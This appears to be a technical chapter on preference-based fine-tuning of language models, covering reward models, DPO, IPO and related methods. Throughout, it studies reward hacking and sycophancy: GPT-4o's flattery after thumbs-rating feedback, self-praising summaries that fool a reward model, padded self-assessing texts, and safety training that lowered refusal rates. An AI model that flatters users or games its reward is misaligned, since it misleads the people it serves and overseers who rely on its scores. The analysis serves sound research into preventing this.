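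The GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users. OpenAI said the signal was often useful because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). But it said the changes in the update had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

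When a new signal dilutes an old one, even a small bias in the new signal can change which answers training favors. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.5 lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 0.4 higher on thumbs ratings. If the primary signal gets 60% of the weight and thumbs ratings get 40%, the flattering answer is behind by 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.14. If the weights are swapped, it is ahead by 0.04, and training makes flattery more likely. OpenAI did not publish the weights it used, so we can't tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

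Choices would have removed some known faults of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A user who gives everything a thumbs-up would have affected training only by picking the better answer, and answers that prompt more people to click would have had no built-in advantage. But flattery is a property of the output, like length in the earlier example, so if people like being flattered, training on choices would have rewarded it too.

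There is some evidence that users did like the new model. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, DeepLearning.AI's account of the episode, reports that some testers found the model slightly "off", but that positive results from A/B tests persuaded OpenAI to release it. In an A/B test, the company gives different users different versions of a product and compares how they respond, rather than showing each user two answers side by side. Seeing a frank answer next to a gushing one might make the flattery easier to notice, and some users might then reject it. OpenAI's account doesn't include a test of this.

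Choosing the better of two answers also gives only short-term feedback, because the user chooses before finding out whether the advice was good. Someone who asks whether to quit a job may prefer the encouraging answer today and regret it in a month. OpenAI said it would revise its feedback to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. That addresses the timing of the judgement, which switching from thumbs to choices would not have changed.

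## Fitting a reward model to the choices first

On the direct route, the developer uses each choice to update the policy once and then has no further use for it. With the two-stage route, the developer instead keeps the choices, fits a reward model to them, and then trains the policy on the reward model's scores. Lambert treats the two-stage route as the basic recipe for language models, starting from a model that can already follow instructions.

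### The pairwise loss

A reward model for text is usually a copy of a language model whose final layer outputs one number, r(y), instead of probabilities for the next token. If a person chose y_w over y_l, the Bradley-Terry model gives that choice a probability of σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)). Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising

loss = −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l))

averaged over all the choices. Write Δ for the gap r(y_w) − r(y_l), φ for the reward model's parameters and η for the step size. One step downhill is then

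φ ← φ + η · (1 − σ(Δ)) · (∇r(y_w) − ∇r(y_l))

The step raises the score of the chosen output and lowers that of the rejected one. Its size depends on 1 − σ(Δ), the probability that the model gave to the opposite choice, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly change it most. This probability is 0.12 if the model already scores the chosen output 2 points higher, 0.5 if the scores are equal, and 0.88 if the model scores the rejected output 2 points higher.

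Misclicks also get this extra weight. When the gap between two outputs' scores is 4, a click for the lower-scored output pushes the gap down about 55 times as hard as a click for the higher-scored one pushes it up. The gap stops growing when the upward and downward pushes from all the clicks balance. If 60% of people choose B over A, the gap settles at log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

When no set of scores reproduces all the choice probabilities, minimizing the loss gives the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove this in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* In the earlier example, people choose B over A 60% of the time, A over C 70% and B over C 80%. If the three pairs are equally common, the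 best scores are about 0.44 for B, 0 for A and −0.89 for C, which predict 61%, 71% and 79%.

Pukdee and colleagues also work out what the reward model learns when every chosen output comes from one source and every rejected output from another, such as a strong model and a weak one. If the two outputs are drawn independently, the best-fitting score is the logarithm of how many times more likely the strong model was to write the output than the weak one. A reward model trained on such data learns to recognise the strong model's writing, including habits that no reader cares about.

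### One choice through both stages

The earlier policy produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If a person picks B over A, the direct route immediately changes the logits by (−0.25, +0.25, 0).

In the first stage of the two-stage method, the click updates the reward model and leaves the policy unchanged. Suppose the reward model is a table of three scores, all starting at zero. With a step size of 1, the click raises B's score to 0.5 and lowers A's to −0.5. In the second stage, the policy samples outputs, the reward model scores them, and those scores replace a person's ratings in the update (r − b) s(y).

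The average score is 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.1, so the average update to the logits is −0.20 for A, +0.18 for B and +0.02 for C. The developer can repeat this update as often as they like without asking people for more choices. With a drift penalty of β = 1, this single choice would lead the policy to settle at about 30% A, 50% B and 20% C.

With many clicks, the scores approach the fitted values of 0.44, 0 and −0.89. The average policy update is then +0.023 for A, +0.146 for B and −0.169 for C. This is almost exactly the same direction as the direct update, (+0.005, +0.033, −0.038), but about four and a half times as large. So where the reward model fits well, both routes push the policy the same way, though they need different numbers of human choices and give different results where the fit is poor.

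### One label, many updates

If people judge each pair of outputs during training, a run of 2,000 steps with 8 pairs per step needs 16,000 new choices. At one minute to read two summaries and pick one, that is about 267 hours of work, and training pauses at every step while people choose. A second run with a different step size needs another 16,000 choices, because the new policy produces different outputs.

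A reward model greatly reduces the number of choices needed. A developer might collect 2,000 choices, fit the model, and use it to score the 32,000 outputs of the full run. A second run needs no new choices. Training directly on the choices, without a reward model, would use up the same 2,000 in 250 steps.

Christiano and colleagues estimate that using a separate reward model cut the human feedback needed by a factor of about 1,000. Their contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to compare each pair of video clips, so the 5,500 choices for an Atari game took about five hours. At the US minimum wage, that labor cost about $36, and the computing cost about $25.

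The saving relies on generalisation. A click on one pair of summaries changes the reward model's scores for similar summaries, including ones the policy hasn't written yet. But the reward model's errors don't average out over a run, as the noise in fresh clicks does.

The control-variate idea from earlier can get more information from a fixed set of choices. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025) first train a larger auxiliary model to predict choices. From the training loss, they subtract the auxiliary model's predicted loss on the labelled pairs, then add its predicted loss on new, unlabelled pairs from the same policy. The two terms cancel on average. The method works for reward models and also for one-stage methods such as DPO, which use the policy's own log-probabilities in place of r. On a dataset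 about helpfulness and harmlessness, judges preferred its outputs to those of the baselines 77% to 81% of the time. Ye and colleagues prove that the gain disappears if the original reward model can represent people's preferences exactly.

### Over-optimisation

The policy moves towards whatever gets high scores, and some outputs get high scores by mistake. Suppose a policy writes three kinds of summary. Plain ones make up 70% and deserve a reward of 0, and good ones make up 29.9% and deserve 1. The remaining 0.1% end with a paragraph of praise for the summary's accuracy. People dislike these, so they deserve −1, but 500 choices contain only about one of them, and the reward model has wrongly learned to give them 3. It scores the other two kinds correctly.

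The table shows the policy that maximises predicted reward minus the drift penalty, for smaller and smaller values of β:

| β | Divergence from start | Self-praising summaries | Predicted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 1.3% | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 1/2 | 0.87 | 12% | 1.03 | 0.55 |
| 1/3 | 3.4 | 55% | 2.05 | −0.14 |
| 1/4 | 6.0 | 91% | 2.81 | −0.81 |

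The predicted reward keeps rising while the true reward rises, levels off and then collapses. A developer who checked for problems before training would probably have found none. Under the starting policy, predicted and true rewards have a correlation of 0.96, and a sample of 300 outputs has about a three in four chance of containing no self-praising summaries.

Gao and colleagues measured this pattern in 2023, using a "gold" reward in place of people. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises their result, the gold reward at first grows like the square root of the divergence K from the starting policy, and falls once K passes some point K*. The square root follows from a short calculation. For a small change, the gain in true reward is roughly the covariance of true and predicted reward divided by β, and K is roughly the variance of the predicted reward divided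 by 2β². Eliminating β gives

gain ≈ ρ · sd(r) · √(2K)

where ρ is the correlation between predicted and true reward and sd(r) is the standard deviation of the true reward. For the second row of the table, this predicts a gain of 0.24, and the actual gain is 0.22. The formula fails later because the correlation changes as the policy moves. Once self-praising summaries are common, a higher predicted reward means a lower true one.

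*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* points out that K* must depend on how many comparisons the reward model was fitted to. In the example, 50,000 choices would contain about a hundred self-praising summaries, enough to correct the score. But a low loss on the available choices doesn't guarantee an accurate reward model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that the discrepancy between learned and true reward can grow without limit even when the pairwise loss is at its minimum. It also proposes a covariance formula for choosing between reward models before training, which needs only samples from the starting model. That would prevent many failed runs, but in the example the samples would have to include self-praising summaries, which make up only one in a thousand.

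Errors about bad outputs do less harm than errors about good ones, because the policy moves away from bad outputs. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reverses the scores of either the best or the worst outputs. When the best outputs are misscored, the results can look acceptable near the starting policy, but the win rate collapses as the policy moves further from it.

The obvious remedy is to collect new choices on the policy's current outputs and refit the model. When Christiano and colleagues gathered choices only at the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. With choices collected throughout training, the reward model could correct such mistakes as they appeared. The researchers asked for choices less often as training went on.

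Refitting slows over-optimisation, but each round improves the policy by less than the round before, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), each update realigned a reward model's scores, but the policy over-optimised them again within 200 steps. That reward model had learned from numerical scores given by a stronger model, not from choices. A version that also learned from the stronger model's written feedback withstood over-optimisation better.

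Skipping the reward model doesn't avoid the problem if the choices are old. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that DPO and related methods deteriorate in a similar way at high divergence, although they never fit a separate reward model. RLOO beat DPO in the experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues, but the reward model may not be the reason, because RLOO also trained on fresh outputs and DPO on stored ones. With fresh choices, if the policy starts to write self-praising summaries, people see them and reject them at the next step.

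### An arbitrary zero and a narrow range

Because choices determine scores only up to a constant for each prompt, a score of 0 has no meaning. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted and rescaled the predicted rewards to have a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation. Subtracting the rewards of other outputs to the same prompt, as RLOO and P3O do, cancels the constant. The constant remains a problem for a developer who discards all outputs that score below zero, or who compares scores across prompts to decide which answers need work.

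How far apart the scores are also matters. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that training is slow if the reward has low variance over the policy's own outputs, however accurately the reward model ranks them. This variance is half the average squared difference between the scores of two samples. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes the minimum time ten times longer.

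Suppose a reward model with scores from −1 to 1 gives gibberish −1 and gives A, B and C scores of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.89. Its ranking is perfect, but the average update to the logits is only (−0.0005, +0.0027, −0.0022). A second model gives A, B and C scores of 0, 1 and 0.2. It wrongly puts C above A, but its average update is (−0.17, +0.20, −0.03). With the same small step size, the less accurate model raises the win rate against the starting policy about 40 times as fast. Rescaling the first model's scores to a standard range wouldn't help much, because most of that range would still separate A, B and C from gibberish, which the policy never writes.

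Razin and colleagues prove that, for policies with a separate logit for each output, training can be arbitrarily slower with a perfectly accurate reward model than with one that gets almost every pair wrong. The second model can be only as accurate as one that ranks a single output correctly against all the others and reverses every other pair. They also show that the best reward model depends on the policy, because scores that separate one policy's outputs may hardly distinguish another's. In experiments with models of up to eight billion parameters, training on an imperfect reward model sometimes worked better than training on the true reward, if the imperfect one gave the policy's outputs more widely spread scores.

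GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which enlarges small differences between scores, along with any errors in them. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call the result an illusory advantage. They trained an image generator with reward models that score one image at a time. Images for the same prompt got nearly identical scores, so after the division, tiny biases determined which images the generator learned from. With one reward model, the images became oversaturated, and with another they became unnaturally dark, while the scores kept rising.

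In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed the same narrowing in agents that plan trips. As the agents improved, a language model acting as judge gave nearly all their plans scores between 0.8 and 0.9. When it scored the same plan repeatedly, the scores varied about as much as they did between different plans.

### Reward models that read both outputs

One response is to replace the single score with a pairwise reward model, which takes two outputs together and returns a winner or a probability of winning. For each output, the developer then has to choose another output to compare it with.

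*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) trains the policy to maximise its win rate against a fixed rival answer for each prompt. The reward model, fitted to about 262,000 human choices, takes two answers and outputs yes or no to whether one is better than the other. The method averages the results from both orders, so an answer compared with itself gets exactly ½, which gives the reward a meaningful zero point. On new pairs from the same source as the training data, the pairwise model matched human choices 69.5% of the time, compared with 65.8% for a model that scores answers separately.

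In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) sample a group of outputs from the policy for each prompt, pick one at random as the rival, and compare all of them with it. The judge writes criteria for the task and a critique of both texts before it scores them. An output gets a weight of +1 if it beats the rival and −1 if it doesn't. This gives twice the one-sided update (o − ½) s(y), with a model choosing instead of a person. If nearly all the outputs in a group get the same verdict, the researchers drop the prompt, since the rival was probably unusually good or bad.

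Pref-GRPO rewards each output by its share of wins within its group, as Swamy and colleagues do. Comparing every pair in a group of eight takes 28 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues reduce this to 14 with a knockout tournament. They first compare each output with one the policy generated greedily, then use the results to keep the best outputs from meeting in the early rounds. Agents trained this way won 32.5% of comparisons with a reference system, while agents trained on all pairings won 32.9% and agents trained only on the comparisons with the greedy output won 27.8%.

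The table compares policies trained on pairwise rewards with policies trained on separate scores. The scales differ from row to row:

| Experiment | Task | Pairwise | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | General ability | 52.3 | 50.9 |
| Jia and colleagues | Chinese writing | 3.84 | 2.83 |
| Wang, Li and colleagues | Images | 69.5 | 63.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Travel planning | 41.8 | 16.4 |
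| *Tournament-GRPO*, all pairs, one pass | Research reports | 46.3 | 42.8 |
| *Tournament-GRPO*, all pairs, two passes | Research reports | 50.6 | 50.7 |

The largest differences come from experiments that changed more than the form of the reward. In the travel experiment, the pairwise judge read the agents' reasoning and tool use, while the judge that gave separate scores saw only the final answers. In the image experiment, the pairwise judge was a different model that reasons before it decides.

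The illusory advantage alone can't explain the improvement in images either. If a judge ranks eight images consistently, their win rates are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, however much the images differ. After normalisation, these win rates give exactly the same weights as eight evenly spaced scores from 0.80 to 0.87. Comparing images directly helps only if the judge makes fewer mistakes on close pairs, or if its verdicts on them are inconsistent enough to cancel out.

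*Tournament-GRPO* has the best-controlled comparison. Its methods use the same judge, training data and number of outputs, and differ only in how they turn judgements into rewards. The pairwise method's lead over the best method with separate scores had disappeared after the second pass. Other ways of using separate scores did badly. A policy trained on one overall score per report improved from 32.1 to 38.6 in the first pass and fell back to 32.1 in the second, possibly because of over-optimisation. But scores for similar tournament settings also moved by several points in either direction between passes, so small differences in these results mean little.

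The writing experiment gives the most direct evidence on exploitation. The policy trained on separate scores wrote texts with a mean length of 1,872, of which 417 was explanation of how well the text met the request. For the policy trained on comparisons, the figures were 1,292 and 58. Some outputs of the policy trained on separate scores degenerated into gibberish early in training, yet it scored higher on a public writing benchmark, 8.87 against 8.29, which Jia and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. They also ran both methods on a model already fine-tuned for writing and asked people to compare the results. The pairwise version won 28 comparisons, lost 18 and tied 120. A split of 28 to 18 could easily be chance, so the advantage may be small when the starting model is good.

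The pairwise judge in that experiment was less accurate than the model it beat. It agreed with people on 57.5% of creative writing pairs. The other model, which scored each text separately and had about twenty times as much training data, agreed on 64.7%. So accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is a poor guide to how a reward model will behave once a policy is optimising against it. *UniCreative* (2026), a later creative-writing system, also uses a pairwise judge, on the grounds that comparisons remove differences in prompt difficulty and resist the bias towards long texts.

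Pairwise judges can also be right for bad reasons. With only two possible answers, a guess is correct half the time, so training a judge to name the winner rewards lucky guesses too. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared judges' critiques with critiques that people had written of the same pairs. When they picked the right winner, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique 26% of the time, and a judge with seven billion parameters did so 44% of the time. Some of these critiques were false, and others complained about trivia and missed the main fault. Rewarding judges for matching the human critiques as well as the human choices made them better at picking winners.

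The choice of rival affects the results too. Xu and colleagues took their fixed rivals from the starting model, using a reward model that scores each answer separately to pick the best of several. With one random answer as the rival, the trained policy scored 39.2 on an internal test. It scored 40.7 with the best of 5, 41.7 with the best of 30, and 41.2 with the best of 50. They suspect the drop at 50 came from the reward model's highest scores being unreliable among so many answers, which would be over-optimisation again, this time in selecting the rival.

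## Training on stored pairs

A developer who has a file of choices can also train the policy on it directly, without fitting a reward model or generating new outputs. The file might hold choices left over from an earlier project, or pairs that a different model wrote. Two methods for this appeared in May 2023. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) adapted a technique called sequence likelihood calibration, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO. Lambert counts SLiC-HF as the first modern method of this type but credits DPO with making the approach popular. DPO made preference training simple enough, and reduced the computation enough, for many more people to try it.

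### From the drift penalty to DPO

DPO has the same objective as the two-stage route, which is average reward minus β times the divergence from the reference model. Consider the policy

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) over all outputs, so that the probabilities add up to one. A little algebra shows that the objective for any policy π equals β log Z minus β times the divergence of π from π*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*. So π* is the best policy.

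Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible output. Rafailov and colleagues avoid it by solving for the reward:

r(y) = β log (π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so β log Z cancels. Let m be how much more the policy favours the chosen output than the reference model does:

m = [log π(y_w) − log π_ref(y_w)] − [log π(y_l) − log π_ref(y_l)]

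For the best policy, the probability of the recorded choice is then σ(βm). DPO adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(βm) over the file. This is the pairwise loss for reward models, with β log (π/π_ref) as the score. One step is

θ ← θ + α · βσ(−βm) · (s(y_w) − s(y_l))

The direction is the same as for a fresh choice, but the weight is new. With β = 0.1, the weight is 0.05 at the start of training, when m = 0. It falls to 0.012 at m = 20 and rises to 0.088 at m = −20. For two outputs of a hundred tokens each, m reaches 20 when training has made every token of the chosen output about 10% more probable and every token of the rejected output about 10% less probable.

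When Rafailov and colleagues left the weight out, the model could degenerate. This is more likely with stored pairs than with fresh ones. An output that has become rare stops appearing in fresh pairs, so training stops lowering its probability. But a stored pair is reused on every pass through the file, and because log π(y_l) has no lower limit, training can keep lowering the probability of the rejected output y_l.

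With enough choices and a flexible enough policy, DPO produces the same policy as the two-stage route. In the three-summary example, the fitted scores were 0.44 for B, 0 for A and −0.89 for C. With β = 1, both routes lead to a policy that produces A 48% of the time, B 44% and C 8%. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) that the two routes lead to the same policy even if no set of rewards reproduces people's choices exactly, as long as the best-fitting rewards are finite.

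Real files often don't meet that last condition. Most pairs have only one click, so the winner has won 100% of the time, and the loss keeps falling however large m becomes. Even if 80% of people prefer one output, three clicks on the same pair will all favour it about half the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that when one of two outputs always wins, DPO converges to a policy that produces only that output, whatever the value of β. They suggest that the two-stage route has less of this problem because reward models usually underfit their data, which keeps the gaps between scores moderate. Stopping DPO training early can have a similar effect.

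### How hard each method pushes

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) to keep the penalty effective. IPO maximises the win rate against the source of the stored outputs, minus the drift penalty. A win rate can't exceed 1, so a unanimous choice no longer implies an infinite reward. The loss is β(m − 1/(2β))², which gives the pair a weight of 1 − 2βm. Apart from a factor of four, this weight matches the one in the earlier procedure for fresh choices with a drift penalty, so with β = 0.1 it again changes sign at m = 5. If a policy starts at 50% for each of two outputs and the first is always chosen, IPO raises its probability to 62% with β = 1 and to 99.3% with β = 0.1.

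SLiC gives each pair a weight of 1 until log π(y_w) exceeds log π(y_l) by a fixed margin, which Zhao and colleagues set to 1, and a weight of 0 after that. SLiC doesn't use a reference model. To limit drift, its loss includes a second term that raises the probability of a good target output, as in ordinary supervised training.

Two other methods need a numerical score for each output. *Contrastive Policy Gradient* (Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) sets the weight to Δr − βm, where Δr is the gap between the two scores. The weight falls to zero when m reaches Δr/β. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) fits βm to the score gap by least squares, which gives almost the same update. Its reference model is the policy from the start of the current round, so m begins each round at zero.

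The table shows the weights for β = 0.1, a score gap of 1 and a SLiC margin of 1. The SLiC weights also apply only when the reference model gives both outputs the same probability. The learning rate can offset differences in overall size, so the weights are best compared within each row.

| Method | Weight on s(y_w) − s(y_l) | m = −20 | m = 0 | m = 20 | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | βσ(−βm) | 0.088 | 0.05 | 0.012 | A choice |
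| IPO | 1 − 2βm | 5 | 1 | −3 | A choice |
| SLiC | 1 below the margin, 0 above | 1 | 1 | 0 | A choice |
| REBEL | 2β(Δr − βm) | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 | Two scores |
| Contrastive Policy Gradient | Δr − βm | 3 | 1 | −1 | Two scores |

DPO and IPO weight misclicks differently. Suppose training has already separated two outputs by 20, and the file also contains a misclick that ranks them the other way. DPO gives that misclick less than twice the weight of a new pair, and never more than β. IPO gives it five times the weight of a new pair and sets no upper limit on the weight.

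Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, arrange such losses by how much information they require, from full reward values to differences in reward to choices alone. A developer who has only choices can still use a loss that needs differences in reward by counting every chosen output as exactly ½ better than its rival. Contrastive Policy Gradient's weight then becomes ½ − βm, which is half of IPO's. Real scores carry information that this constant doesn't, and they can come from sources other than preferences, such as a program that tests whether generated code works.

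A developer who has both choices and scores can add the scores to DPO. In *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) change the weight to βσ(offset − βm), where the offset grows with the score gap. An offset of 2 raises the starting weight from 0.05 to 0.088, and m must be 20 higher than in plain DPO for the weight to fall to the same level. They tested the method by training a small model to write positive film reviews. Of the runs with the best trade-offs between reward and drift, all of those trained on 5,000 pairs used the offset, as did two-thirds of those trained on 7,500.

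### When another model wrote the pairs

When both outputs come from the current policy, a developer can drop the rejected term without changing the average update, because s(y) averages to zero. Over a stored file it usually doesn't. The average of s(y) over the file is the gradient of ordinary supervised training on the file, so it makes the policy imitate whoever wrote the outputs. Ignoring the weights, we get

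average of ½ s(y_w) = average of ¼ (s(y_w) − s(y_l)) + ½ × average of s(y)

Training on the chosen outputs alone therefore adds imitation to the contrast between the two outputs, while training on the rejected outputs alone, with −½ s(y_l), subtracts the same amount of it.

Suppose the three-summary policy, which produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, trains on pairs from an older model that produced them with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. People's preferences are the same as before, with B the best and C the worst. The average updates to the logits are:

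| Update | Change to A | Change to B | Change to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen only | −0.13 | −0.01 | +0.14 |
| Rejected only | +0.17 | +0.09 | −0.26 |
| Both | +0.02 | +0.04 | −0.06 |

Training on the chosen outputs alone makes C more likely, even though people like it least, because C makes up most of the file and so is often chosen. Training on the rejected outputs alone raises the probability of A more than that of B, because the older model wrote A much less often than the policy does. Only the update with both terms puts the three summaries in the right order.

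Zhao and colleagues ran a version of this comparison on 64,000 human choices between summaries from other models. They judged the results with a ranking model fitted to the same choices. Their starting model beat human-written reference summaries 45.0% of the time. Further supervised training on the chosen summaries raised this to 51.7%, while SLiC, which also used the rejected ones, reached 82.9%. SLiC's summaries averaged 41 words, compared with 31 for the further supervised training, so a bias toward length in the ranking model may account for part of the gap.

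Even with both terms, the average update isn't the gradient of the policy's win rate, because it weights each output by how often it appears in the file rather than how often the policy produces it. Training can still reach the intended policy. Flet-Berliac and colleagues prove that if the reference model and the sources of the pairs can all produce the same set of outputs, the objective of Contrastive Policy Gradient has a single maximum, the policy proportional to π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β). The method doesn't need importance ratios, which would require the probability that the source gave to each output, and that probability is unknown for text written by people.

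The proof depends on using the right baseline, because with stored outputs the baseline affects both the noise and what the policy learns. Each output's baseline must be the average reward, including the drift penalty, of the outputs it could have been paired with. Subtracting the reward of the other output in the pair gives this baseline on average.

The assumption about outputs is harder to satisfy. A file can't cover every summary that a language model might write, and the losses contain no term for outputs that nobody compared. Suppose the file compares only A and B, and the loss is lowest when B is twice as likely as A. A policy with 20% A, 40% B and 40% C and a policy with 1% A, 2% B and 97% C both reach that minimum. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a similar example with infinitely many best policies. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*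 (2023) makes the related point that DPO and IPO limit how far the ratio of the two compared outputs' probabilities moves from its value in the reference model, but not how far each probability moves.

### When the chosen output becomes less likely

Since the loss depends only on the gap between the two outputs, it can fall while both become less likely, as long as the rejected output's probability drops faster. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of the chosen outputs falls. The lost probability goes to other outputs, which may be just as good or much worse.

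For a small step, the change in log π(y_w) is proportional to

s(y_w) · s(y_w) − s(y_w) · s(y_l)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The chosen output becomes less likely if the second product is larger than the first. This happens when the two gradients point in similar directions and the gradient of the rejected output is longer. It can't happen in a policy with a separate logit for each output, where a step on a pair always makes the chosen output more likely. In a neural network, similar outputs share parameters.

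Suppose a model answers a question with "No" 60% of the time, "Never" 10% and "Yes" 30%, and one parameter controls how negative the answer is. Raising the parameter by 1 adds 2 to the logit of "Never", adds 1 to that of "No" and subtracts 1 from that of "Yes". Then s(No) is 0.5 and s(Never) is 1.5. If people choose "No" over "Never", the expression above is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, so "No" becomes less likely. The update lowers the parameter because "No" is less negative than "Never", and this makes "Yes" more likely. Once the parameter has fallen by 1, the ratio of "No" to "Never" has risen from 6 to 16, as intended, but the probabilities are now 21% for "No", 1.3% for "Never" and 78% for "Yes".

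Razin and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They took prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, trained each model to give the preferred one-word answer, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen answer's probability during training, averaged over ten runs:

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen answer | Notable answers that gained |
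|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Variants of "No" and "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "No" and "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "Sure", also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |

The largest fall in probability was harmless because the lost probability went to other spellings of the same answer, such as lower-case "yes". Most of the harmful cases involved two answers with similar meanings. Earlier work had attributed displacement to long outputs, large datasets or limited model capacity, but these experiments produced it with one prompt and one-token answers.

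The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models each answer a set of unsafe prompts twice. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred, and a reward model broke ties. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so most of the training pairs compared one refusal with another. DPO reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. After training, some prompts that had received two refusals got a harmful answer.

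Each model had written its own pairs, so the outputs came from the policy at the start of training, but the pairs stayed the same while the policy changed. If the developer had drawn new pairs during training, more and more of them would have contained a harmful answer next to a refusal, and the judge would have rejected the harmful one. Razin and colleagues didn't test this, but fresh choices correct over-optimisation in the same way.

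Their own remedy is to filter the data. They score each pair by how similar its two outputs look inside the model. Before the model predicts each token, it computes a list of numbers called a hidden embedding. To get the score, they add up the embeddings for each output, take the product of the two sums, and subtract the product of the chosen output's sum with itself. The score has the same form as the expression above, with embeddings in place of gradients, and computing it takes only one pass through the file. On a general dataset of instructions, the probability of the chosen outputs fell more for subsets with higher scores and rose for subsets with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one output into the other did not predict the falls.

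Keeping only the 5% of unsafe-prompt pairs with the lowest scores, adjusted for length, prevented the drop in refusals. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. So the filter discards at least 85% of these pairs, including most of the close comparisons. This did little harm in this experiment because the developer didn't care which refusal the model gave. It would do more harm if the training were meant to teach the model people's preferences between similar answers.

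Another remedy is to add a supervised term, λ s(y_w), which raises the chosen output directly. SLiC already includes such a term. Adding the term also prevented the drop in refusals, but the filter raised refusal rates further. The term brings back some imitation of the file, and its weight relative to the DPO term grows during training. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, it is a fifth of the DPO weight at m = 0 and almost equal to it at m = 20.

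A third option is to use better pairs. Razin and colleagues also ran DPO on answers written by a range of other models and labelled by people. The chosen answers became more likely and refusals didn't drop. So pairs from another model can be safer than a model's own pairs if the two outputs differ in the way that matters. DPO has also improved general instruction following in many projects, which suggests that displacement is often harmless there. The training loss doesn't show whether displacement is happening, so a developer has to track the log-probability of the chosen outputs separately and read samples from the policy.

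### Stored pairs compared with fresh ones

Online DPO trains on new pairs instead of a stored file. The current policy generates two outputs, a person or a model picks the better one, and the developer applies the DPO update. Guo and colleagues introduced this version in 2024, using a language model to make the choices. They also made online versions of IPO and SLiC. Human judges preferred the outputs of the online methods to those of the offline ones about 66% of the time on average.

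Zhao and colleagues had already found something similar with SLiC, though the advantage was smaller. When they trained on stored pairs from other models, the summaries kept getting longer, and the checkpoint they selected with the ranking model had a win rate of 82.9%. When they instead sampled pairs from their own starting model and labelled them with the ranking model, training was stable and the win rate was 86.2%. With labels from a reward model that scores each summary separately, the win rate was only 82.4%, so the source of the labels mattered about as much as the source of the outputs.

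*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) examined this in a controlled experiment that compared offline DPO with iterative DPO. Iterative DPO fits a preference model to the stored choices, uses it to label new outputs from the policy, and repeats this for several rounds. Both methods started from the same models, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, and the same choices. A separate reward model stood in for people, so the true preferences were known.

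Iterative DPO won at both sizes, although it had no additional information about what people prefer. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the preference model. Its estimates were closer to the true probabilities than those they got by using the DPO policy's log-probabilities as scores, and it was also more accurate on newly generated outputs. A network with a separate output for the score seems to learn preferences more easily than one that has to express them through the probability of every token.

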